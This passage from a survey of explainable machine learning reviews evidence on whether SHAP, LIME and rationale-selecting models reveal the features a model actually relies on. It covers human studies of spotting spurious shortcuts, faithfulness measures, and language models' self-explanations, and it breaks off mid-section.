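Preparing the data differently can also change the score of a feature that a model relies on. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* kept a random forest fixed and rounded people's ages to a few values before entering them. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94% of people, depending on the rounding, the predicted class stayed the same but age's KernelSHAP score changed considerably. The changed scores may be correct, since the forest received a different age. LIME's score for age usually changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the same data, so any effect of the rounding would have been hard to detect.

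Zhang and colleagues also used their network to check tests such as pixel flipping. One version of pixel flipping adds pixels back in order of their scores instead of removing them. Its ranking of the attribution methods correlated at 0.42 with the correct ranking. When they made the network respond unpredictably to colours it was not designed to handle, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar images, the correlation fell to 0.02. Good results on such a test are therefore weaker evidence than good results on a model whose workings are known.

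### Intervening inside a language model

Another approach is to directly change the internal parts of an existing model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activity in one layer of the model into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe.

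They then increased the features or set them to zero, one at a time, inside the language model and measured how strongly the model favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Across 116 features, the size of a feature's SHAP score correlated only modestly with the size of the effect of increasing that feature (rank correlation of 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a non-linear one). SHAP's averaged scores did not predict the direction of the effects at all.

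For the non-linear probe, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement among attribution methods is therefore not good evidence that a feature has the effect they assign to it.

However, SHAP's scores for the linear probe were exact, so the study does not show that SHAP was wrong about the probe. The probe may have used features that are associated with sentiment but have little effect on the language model's next word. A loan model can likewise use features that are associated with repayment but do not cause it, except that here the causes are inside another model rather than in the world.

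Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences and tested whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features whose activity had changed. SHAP did this fairly well when they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but it scored 0.52 when they deleted a sentence's only emotional word. As with the missing watermarks, the attributions were worse at showing the effect of something absent.

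### When attributions find a shortcut

Attributions are most likely to expose a shortcut that is visible, confined to a small part of the input, and already suspected. A hospital tag and a single word both meet the first two conditions, while a blurred background meets neither. LIME can remove a single word without changing the rest of the text.

Users have to choose the right case to explain, so it matters whether they already suspect a particular signal. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected signal and explaining the class it goes with. Even then, the false alarms in their experiments show that a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model uses it.

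But someone who already suspects a tag can add it to some images and see whether the predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to decide which models were spurious. Attributions would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but the evidence for them is weakest there. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before relying on it, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights that feature.

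## Human studies: do people find spurious features with attributions?

An attribution that correctly highlights a spurious feature is no use if the person looking at it doesn't notice the problem. Only experiments with people can test whether they notice. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that researchers run these experiments less often than computational tests, and that the evidence on whether explanations help users is mixed.

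### Wolves, huskies and snow

In the best-known study, from the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photos by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

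Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten new photos with the classifier's predictions. The classifier was wrong about two of them, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

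| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The classifier did rely on snow, so the students who mentioned it were right, but they had to recognise for themselves that snow was a spurious feature.

The study is weaker evidence of how much LIME helped, because no control group looked at the photos twice without explanations. Twelve students had thought of snow on their first look, and others might have done so on a second. Hearing the same questions again may also have made them suspicious. The students knew about spurious correlations from their training, which is why Ribeiro and colleagues chose them. The classifier's flaw was also unusually easy to spot, since one visible feature decided every prediction.

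### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people without such training, using the classifier that relied on words like "Posting" to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. They made a second version by manually removing many of the misleading words from the training data. To test both versions outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

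| | Newsgroup test posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by test accuracy would pick the wrong classifier. For each version of the experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 100 crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion. The workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with at most six words for each of six posts, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Most picked the cleaned classifier. They did best when LIME produced the explanations and a program chose posts that covered many important words, but they also did well with explanations from the simpler greedy method.

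In another experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each saw ten posts, with ten highlighted words per post, and marked words to delete. Ten workers took part in the first round, which produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new workers then cleaned each of these, and five more cleaned each of the results, which produced 250 classifiers by the end of the third round. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. With posts chosen by the program, the workers removed about 200 words along each path, and at least half of them agreed on 174.

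These results are impressive for people with no experience of machine learning. This experiment also lacked a group without explanations, but Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed its serious problems.

The task suited the participants because they could see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) warns that people's prior beliefs can distort tests of explanations, and recommends including poor models whose predictions differ from what people believe. Someone who prefers the more sensible-looking list of words will choose the better model if the shortcut looks irrelevant, but could reject a good medical model for using a suppressor variable or accept a bad one whose shortcut sounds plausible.

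### The wolf test with control groups

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the wolf and husky test with 242 crowd workers and proper controls. It measured whether people had learned how the classifier behaved, rather than asking them about trust.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five photos with the classifier's predictions and then guessed its predictions for seven new photos. Some participants saw attribution maps with the first five photos, but nobody saw a map while guessing. Half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, so recognising the animal was not enough to do well.

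One control group saw only the predictions, and the other saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the photo without using the classifier. The second group shows whether any map would help by making people pay more attention.

Colin and colleagues ran the same experiment on two other tasks. One was to distinguish two families of leaves, which is hard for non-botanists. The other was to tell kit foxes from red foxes, which the classifier often confused. The table gives the share of correct guesses in the last round for the controls and three of the six attribution methods.

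| | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Uninformative maps | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| GradCAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

For wolves and huskies, all three methods in the table were significantly better than predictions alone. Colin and colleagues did not test LIME, but occlusion resembles it because both cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes. The benefit in the original wolf study is therefore probably real, even though that study couldn't prove it.

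No method helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that an attribution map shows where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether its shape, size or colour mattered. To support this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. Snow and grass look very different, so viewers can identify the shortcut from the location alone.

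They also compared each method's usefulness to people with its score on a pixel-flipping test of faithfulness. Methods with better scores were not more useful, and if anything were slightly less useful.

### When nobody mentions the shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether people can find a shortcut that nobody has told them about. Their 200 participants judged dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted signal. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals.

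Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad, the only attribution method in the study.
- TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as a hospital tag, that someone has chosen and supplied example images for.
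- A ranking of the training images that most influenced the prediction.

The table gives the median ratings. A useful explanation should lower the rating of the spurious model but not that of the normal one.

| | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
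| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for participants who had not been warned. This is fair if "effective" means getting people to reject the spurious model, since no median rating fell below 3. But SmoothGrad and TCAV significantly lowered that model's median rating, from 4 to 3, while the normal model's stayed at 4. These explanations seem to have made people less confident in the spurious model without convincing them that it was bad.

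Among participants who were warned about possible spurious signals, only those given TCAV rejected the spurious model, and only when the signal was visible. The median rating with SmoothGrad was 3, not significantly different from the control. The warning alone did not help, since participants who saw only predictions still gave the spurious model a 4.

TCAV may have worked better because it tests for a specific feature that the user suspects and names. A high score for "hospital tag" is easier to understand than a bright area on a map. The names seem to matter, because *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) found that users struggled to interpret concepts that a program had discovered. In that study, neither those concepts nor counterfactual explanations were significantly better than a baseline that used only the model's outputs.

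The ratings indirectly measure whether people found the signal. Someone could notice a tag and still give the model a 3 because it usually gets the breed right, or could give it a low rating because the maps look messy.

### Why the early and later results differ

The lack of a control group in the wolf study can't be the whole explanation, because Colin and colleagues found a clear benefit with two controls. The choice of attribution method can't be the whole explanation either, because SmoothGrad helped people predict the wolf classifier but didn't lead people to reject the spurious dog classifiers.

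The two studies used very different shortcuts. Snow is easy to see, covers much of the photo and determined every prediction. The signals in the dog study included a blurred background, which is hard to see. Each spurious model also associated its signal with only one of ten breeds, so a participant could look at many correct and sensible predictions that didn't depend on the signal.

The choice of images also made the wolf study easier. Its ten photos included a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, the two cases that best separate the animal from the background. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut can't deliberately choose such cases.

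Prior suspicion probably mattered too. Nearly half the students thought of snow before they saw any explanation, and the researchers had asked them how the classifier worked. The newsgroup workers compared two classifiers or looked for words to delete, so they knew there was something to find. In the dog study, half the participants had no such hint. None of these experiments varied all these conditions separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

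### Reading a score as advice

People who correctly notice a high-scoring feature can still draw the wrong conclusion from it, for example that the score shows how the prediction would change if the feature changed. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants used the sign and size of a feature's contribution to judge which way to change the feature. But a negative contribution doesn't show whether raising the feature would raise or lower the prediction, as the three savings models with the same score of +0.2 illustrate.

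Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people in the UK for a similar mistake. They used two simple models that predicted the risk of a disease, and four kinds of explanation, including a bar chart of feature importance. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it gave enough information to assess and one that it didn't. For example, the chart might show that glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index (BMI) would raise the predicted risk. The correct answer to the second kind of statement was always "cannot infer".

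The importance chart was one of the two easiest explanations to understand, but also one of the two that people most often read too much into. Participants who made this mistake were more confident than those who recognised the chart's limits. The charts described the models accurately, so the mistakes did not come from unfaithful explanations. But the charts covered the whole model instead of one prediction. The questions were also about the model's output, so the study doesn't show whether people thought that BMI causes the disease.

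### From the prediction to the world

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, directly measured people's beliefs about the world. They used counterfactual explanations, so their results may not fully apply to attribution scores.

In the first experiment, 93 people imagined advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also got an explanation for each factor, for example, that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

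Participants answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they would expect people with that factor to earn more (association), and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of earning more (causation). For example, a penthouse may be a sign of a high salary, but renting one is unlikely to increase Tom's salary.

The explanations made people significantly more willing to recommend the factors than either other group was. They did not significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, compared with the group that saw only the prediction. People therefore seem to have treated a statement about the program as evidence about what would help Tom. The effect was small, and it was not significant for education and job sector, which participants already considered good ways to raise a salary. A second experiment with 271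 people found the same pattern.

Attribution scores might have a weaker effect because they don't describe a change. But participants in *Explanation Navigator* inferred a change anyway, and *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* found published researchers treating the scores as features' effects on the outcome.

A field experiment shows that SHAP scores can affect real decisions, but it doesn't show exactly how people interpret the scores. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) studied job counsellors in a European Union country who assessed whether newly unemployed people would stay out of work for a year or more. At three job centres, 79 counsellors saw a model's risk assessment and the six features with the most relevant SHAP scores, while 77 counsellors at three other centres saw only the assessment. All could overrule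 the model.

The model tended to associate a college education with higher risk, whereas the counsellors seemed to believe it lowered risk. Wan and colleagues analysed 5,728 cases that the model rated high risk. Showing SHAP scores reduced the accuracy of the final assessments by about 10 percentage points more when college education was among the six features than when it was not. Most of this extra loss came from cases in which the counsellors overruled the model.

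Wan and colleagues think that the surprising feature drew attention away from the others, and that the counsellors gave it too much causal weight. This is plausible, but they did not ask the counsellors how they understood the scores. Reading the scores causally could produce this mistake, because a degree can help people find work even if graduates who register as unemployed tend to stay unemployed for longer. The experiment also randomised only six job centres, so other differences between the centres may have affected the results.

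### Warnings and wording

Tešić and Hahn's second experiment tested a remedy. Half of the participants read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a high salary does not necessarily cause one. They also saw a reminder before answering the questions about each factor. For participants who were shown explanations, the note added that the explanations were also about correlations.

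The note significantly reduced participants' willingness to recommend the factors, to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. It did not significantly change how well participants thought the factors predicted salary, so they didn't simply dismiss the AI system. This is encouraging, but they saw the note repeatedly and answered straight away. A warning read once in a manual may do less. SHAP's documentation has such a warning, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, but analysts can make a SHAP chart without opening that page.

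Describing the pattern behind a feature may also help. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) studied people who saw words that a model used to detect fake reviews. When shown only the words, participants either ignored them or made up explanations with no basis in the model's behaviour. When they also saw descriptions of the language patterns behind the words, they compared the model's reasoning with their own and relied on it more selectively. But they tended to accept descriptions that matched their existing beliefs, so the descriptions may not correct a mistaken belief about what causes the outcome.

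A general warning has a similar limit. In Tešić and Hahn's experiment, the note warned people not to treat the explanations as evidence of causes but could not identify which factors really raise a salary, so it lowered recommendations for almost all the factors.

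## Models that select a rationale before predicting

LIME and SHAP explain an already trained model, so their scores can misdescribe it. An alternative is to train a model that first selects part of its input, called the rationale, and then predicts from that part alone. By contrast, a reason written by a language model may have played no part in its answer. But the words in a rationale may still be only spuriously correlated with the answer, and the model can also learn to encode the answer in which words it selects.

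### A generator and a predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this design for text. A network called the generator reads the whole text X and produces a mask M, with a one for each word to keep and a zero for each word to drop. A second network, the predictor, receives only the kept words,

Z = M · X,

and predicts the outcome from them. For a beer review that gives five stars for looks, the generator might keep "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and drop the rest.

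Nobody tells the generator which words are right. The two networks train together to minimise

[Y − prediction(Z)]² + λ₁ · Σ Mₜ + λ₂ · Σ |Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁|.

The first term is the prediction error. The second grows with the number of kept words, and the third with the number of switches between keeping and dropping. Six adjacent words in the middle of a review require two switches, while six scattered words require twelve, so the third term is smaller when the kept words form phrases.

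The mask either keeps or drops each word, so training can't improve it through small adjustments. Instead, the generator gives each word a probability of being kept, and training samples masks from these probabilities and makes those with a low loss more likely. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) uses the same two networks, but replaces the selection step with a smooth approximation and penalizes rationales that miss a target length.

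Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In about 1,000 test reviews, people had marked which sentences discussed each aspect. The words the model selected came from the marked sentences 96% of the time for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate. For words chosen using attention weights, the figures were 81%, 88% and 65%.

However, the researchers had made the task easier by training the model on reviews where the ratings for different aspects were less correlated. Across all the reviews, the average correlation was about 0.64, which they thought could confuse the model.

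### How a dropped word can still matter

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) states that the design ensures the selected words were responsible for the classification. This is true of the predictor, which receives only those words. But the generator reads the whole text, so an unselected word can still affect the prediction by changing which words the generator selects.

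*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Suppose a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If a patient's level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The generator can read the troponin level and pass on only the relevant image, and the predictor can tell from the type of image which rule to apply. Troponin never appears in the rationale, although changing it could change the prediction.

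Jethani and colleagues proved that, when outcomes branch in this way, the best solution to the training objective leaves out any feature that only decides the branch. Including it would lengthen the rationale without making the predictions more accurate. The feature still helps cause the prediction, and an attribution method such as LIME or SHAP could detect it if applied to both networks together.

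The rationale also doesn't explain why the generator kept those words or how the predictor combined them.

### Why the most informative phrase may be spurious

Training for accuracy favours the rationale that carries the most information about the outcome,

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, show why this is not enough to find a cause.

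Suppose a reviewer rates a beer's smell as good or bad and writes three sentences. The first describes the smell and is the basis for the rating. The second gives an overall verdict, which the rating influences. The third describes the taste, which is related to the smell and the overall verdict but not directly to the rating. Each sentence is positive or negative and agrees with the rating 90% of the time. All three therefore carry the same amount of information about the rating, roughly 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. If the rationale can contain only one sentence, the training objective does not favor the one about smell.

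Chang and colleagues also trained the standard design on the beer reviews with the most correlated ratings, which Lei and colleagues had avoided. When the model had to predict the appearance rating from a 20-word rationale, only about 14% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance. Chang and colleagues used 10,000 training reviews, compared with at least 80,000 in the original study, so the correlations may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, the design's early success seems to have depended heavily on the choice of data.

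### Passing the answer through the choice of words

The generator can also pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of words, regardless of what they mean. Suppose every message to a company contains both "please" and "now". The generator could classify the whole message, then keep only "please" for complaints and only "now" for other messages. The predictor would only have to learn that "please" stands for a complaint. The predictions would be accurate and the rationales short, but neither word would have anything to do with complaints.

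Jethani and colleagues observed this with L2X, a method that also trains a selector and a predictor together. When the selector could choose only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits correctly, more than the brightness of one pixel would allow. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the digit in the position of the pixel. Jethani and colleagues also proved that when the objective penalises longer selections, the optimal solution never selects more than one feature, provided that the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

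Their remedy is to train the predictor on random subsets of the features. The choice of features then carries no information while the predictor is learning, so a selector can't later use it as a code. Three years later, *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) still found that no existing method could rule out such codes.

Another option is to give the selector a different task. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) describes a model that looks for sentences containing evidence for a list of features, and a separate classifier that predicts from those sentences. Because the selector's task is to find evidence rather than help the classifier, it should be less likely to develop a code.

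### Correlations that selection creates

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that selecting a rationale can create a spurious correlation even when the original data contain none.

For example, take 100 positive and 100 negative reviews that all contain full stops and commas. A full stop says nothing about whether a review is positive. But suppose that, early in training, the generator happens to keep a full stop from 90 of the positive reviews and 10 of the negative ones, and a comma from the rest. Among the rationales, a full stop now goes with a positive review 90% of the time. If T is the full stop and g is the generator, then

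P(Y | T) = P(Y), but P(Y | T, g) ≠ P(Y).

The predictor receives only the rationales, so it learns to associate full stops with positive reviews. This rewards the generator for selecting full stops from positive reviews, which strengthens the correlation. Liu and colleagues show a hand-picked case where the standard design selected only a full stop as its rationale for a positive rating.

Liu and colleagues also trained a generator to keep about 10% of each review without rewarding it for accuracy, so its selections were more or less random. A predictor trained on these selections was right about 95% of the time on the training reviews, while one trained on full reviews was right only about 58% of the time when given the same selections. They conclude that the selections contained little real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

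This experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from the figures. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised chance patterns in the training set. The second had never been trained on fragments, which could also have lowered its accuracy.

Their remedy adds a third network, the attacker, which selects words from each review to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned to treat full stops as evidence of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative one. The training procedure then trains the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, assigning each class a probability of 50%. If the predictor relies on words that really are positive, most negative reviews will contain few for the attacker to select.

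The attacker succeeded very often against the standard design, but only about half the time with the remedy, which is close to chance. Some of the successes against the standard design may have come from reviews that mix praise and criticism, where the attacker could select words that really do express the opposite sentiment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such reviews exist, but argue that the predictor will still learn the right meaning of positive words as long as those words are more common in positive reviews.

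The remedy also brought the rationales closer to those that people had marked. It improved on the standard design in all 12 comparisons on beer and hotel reviews, by 0.9 to 13.6 points on a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall. Each comparison used only one random seed, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all 12.

### Rationales that hold in every environment

Other methods try to exclude spurious correlations that are already in the data. Chang and colleagues divide the data into environments, such as different brands of beer, and look for a rationale whose relationship with the outcome is the same in all of them. If E is the environment, the requirement is

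Y ⊥ E | Z,

which means that once Z is known, the environment gives no further information about the outcome.

In their three-sentence example, suppose descriptions of the smell are positive 50% of the time for one brand and 60% for another. The sentence about smell agrees with the rating 90% of the time for both. A positive overall verdict goes with a good rating 90% of the time for the first brand and 92.6% for the second, while a negative verdict goes with a bad rating 90% of the time for the first and 86.7% for the second. Because these figures differ between the brands, the overall verdict fails the requirement.

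To apply this idea, they train two predictors on the same rationales and include the environment of each case in the input to only one of them. If that predictor is more accurate, the relationship between the rationale and the label depends on the environment, and they penalize the generator.

The new method was tested on film reviews with a comma or full stop added to the start of each sentence. The punctuation matched the correct label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but it usually matched the wrong label in the test reviews. The standard design selected the added punctuation in 78% of test reviews, while the new method never did. Accuracy on these reviews was 72% for the standard design and 87% for the new method.

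This is a large improvement, but the method assumes that the true cause has the same relationship with the outcome in every environment and that spurious features do not. If the punctuation had matched the label 80% of the time in both environments, the requirement would not have excluded it. Postcode in the original loan model could also meet the requirement. If the lender treats each year as an environment and the proportion of high earners in each postcode stays the same, the repayment rates will stay at 84% and 69%. The method also can't select income if the lender never recorded it.

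### Testing whether a word is necessary and sufficient

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, do not need several environments. They build on *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021), which calls a feature non-spurious if adding it where it is absent would change the label, and efficient if removing it where it is present would change the label. For each selected word j, they estimate the probability that it is both necessary and sufficient for the label y:

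P(Y = y | word j kept) − P(Y = y | word j dropped),

with the text and the other selections fixed. The training objective rewards the generator for choosing words with a high value.

The formula relies on a causal graph in which someone reads a text, marks the important words and then decides on a label from the marked words. It also relies on three assumptions:

- The observed label is the one that the observed selection would produce.
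- The text contains every common cause of the selection and the label.
- Making a wrong selection never changes a wrong label into the right one. (Without this assumption, the formula gives only a lower bound, or zero if the difference is negative.)

The graph is reasonable for people who label reviews. It is much less plausible for medical records, where Zhang and colleagues also used the method to predict an eye disease from insurance claims. A code on a claim doesn't cause the disease, though it may be good evidence of it.

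The estimate also has a problem. Zhang and colleagues calculate it by dropping a word from the rationale and running the predictor again, which directly measures whether the word causes the prediction. If the predictor has learned to rely on a spurious word, dropping that word will also change its output.

In their own punctuation test, the method helped but did not solve the problem. They added a comma or full stop to the start of beer reviews, and the choice of mark matched the label 80% of the time. The table shows how often each method selected the added punctuation.

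| | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| Invariant rationalization | 40.3% | 7.2% |
| Causal rationalization | 37.9% | 3.0% |

Invariant rationalization often selected the punctuation for aroma here, although it never did in its own test. Its success may depend on how the researchers construct the environments.

### Three measures of faithfulness

To compare rationales with attribution scores, researchers need a measure that applies to both. Three common ones start from s(x), the model's score for its predicted class:

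- **Sufficiency** is s(x) − s(x with only the rationale). A low value is good, because it means that the rationale alone supports the prediction.
- **Comprehensiveness** is s(x) − s(x without the rationale). A high value is good, because it means that the prediction depends on the rationale.
- **Infidelity** is the average of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]², where φ is the list of attribution scores and I is a random change to the input. A low value is good, because it means that the scores predict how the model responds to changes.

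An analyst can turn attribution scores into a rationale by keeping the features with the highest scores.

The complaint model f = 0.1 + 0.6·z₁ + 0.2·z₁·z₃ outputs 0.9 for "refund please now". Its possible rationales include the following.

| Rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "Now" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "Refund" and "now" | 0 | 0.8 |

Adding "now" to "refund" improves sufficiency but doesn't change comprehensiveness. If infidelity is measured by removing one word at a time, the best attribution scores are the resulting drops in the output, which are 0.8 for "refund", 0 for "please" and 0.2 for "now". The Shapley values of 0.7, 0 and 0.1 have slightly worse infidelity, even though they are exactly right by their own definition.

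Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the three measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They constructed a model with four features and a score of 20 for the full input, and compared three lists of attribution scores. The two features with the highest scores in each list formed the rationale.

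| Attribution scores | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure picks a different winner. The example proves that the measures can disagree, but not how often they do in practice.

Shanklin and colleagues think that the disagreement arises because it is unclear what an explanation means about the model. A rationale could mean that its words are necessary for the prediction or that they are sufficient, and one can be true without the other. They recommend choosing a measure according to how people will use the explanation. In the United States, for instance, lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure from researchers at the bank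 Wells Fargo that picks these reasons by their Shapley values. They found that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices but doesn't settle others.

### Both approaches on unfamiliar text

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, used six datasets of film, business and product reviews to evaluate both approaches on sources that the models had not been trained on. They tested five attribution methods, including attention weights and integrated gradients but not LIME or SHAP, on BERT models trained on full texts. They measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and rescaled both so that higher values are better.

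The researchers expected the attributions to be less faithful on unfamiliar reviews, but the values often rose. The table shows some of the comprehensiveness results. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

| Training reviews → test reviews | Random scores | Attention | DeepLift | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp → Yelp | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
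| Yelp → films (IMDB) | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Instruments → instruments | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Instruments → groceries | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The values for random scores rose too, so the models' greater sensitivity to missing words in general accounted for much of the apparent improvement. For the model trained on instrument reviews and tested on groceries, random scores beat both attention and DeepLift. Random scores beat DeepLift on both measures even when a model was trained and tested on grocery reviews. Only scaled attention beat random scores in every case.

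Chrysostomou and Aletras sensibly recommend reporting the result for random scores alongside every attribution method. Without that baseline, a comprehensiveness of 0.25 could be mistaken for evidence of faithfulness, even though random scores reach 0.27.

They did not apply the same measures to the models that select a rationale first. Such a model would automatically get a perfect sufficiency score if the rationale was passed directly to the predictor. Instead, they measured accuracy on the unfamiliar reviews, which was comparable to that of models trained on full texts. Selecting a rationale therefore need not reduce accuracy much, but this result doesn't show which approach better identifies the causes of a prediction.

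One of the models they tested combines the two approaches. It uses attribution scores from one model to select words, then trains a new classifier on those words alone. The new classifier can't use any other words, even if the scores were wrong about which words mattered to the first model.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment with planted articles tested more directly whether rationales contain the words a model relies on, but it did not include LIME or SHAP either.

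### The case for built-in explanations

Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. Liu and colleagues cite her argument as part of a wider reaction against unreliable post-hoc explanations. They say models with built-in explanations are usually more faithful because the prediction comes from the explanation.

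Anyone can check exactly what a rationale model's predictor received, which is an advantage over LIME, whose scores depend on the bandwidth and the way of removing words. If the rationale is a hospital tag, the predictor can't have used the rest of the X-ray. But a rationale model is only partly interpretable, because both the generator and the predictor are usually neural networks. The troponin example and the one-pixel classifier show that how the generator selects a rationale can matter as much as the rationale itself.

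A rationale can also be faithful without being a cause of the outcome. Chang and colleagues note that a spurious rationale may still faithfully reflect the model's behaviour. If the lender turned its original loan model into a rationale model, the rationale would be the applicant's postcode. The predictor would use the postcode, even though it has no effect on repayment.

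## Language models that explain their own answers

When asked, a large language model can give a reason for its answer, called a self-explanation, as a list of important words or a few sentences of prose. A self-explanation looks like the output of a rationale model, but nothing in the language model's design makes its answer depend on the explanation. The predictor in a rationale model receives only the selected words, whereas a language model has access to the whole question when it answers, whatever words it lists afterwards.

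Suppose a language model labels "refund please now" as a complaint and gives "refund" as its reason. It could have relied on "please" instead. The model writes its reason by choosing likely next words, and "refund" is the word most people would give. Asking for the reason before the answer doesn't solve the problem, because the answer can then depend on the written reason but also on the rest of the message.

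### Masking the words a model lists

In an early study, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to classify film reviews and either list the most important words or score each word. They compared these self-explanations with LIME and occlusion, which removes one word at a time. No method was clearly more faithful than the others, although the methods often disagreed about which words mattered.

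In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. The models classified short sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and checked long news articles for signs of forced labour, such as excessive overtime. When a model answered correctly, the researchers asked it which parts of the text supported its answer. People had already marked supporting parts in the same texts.

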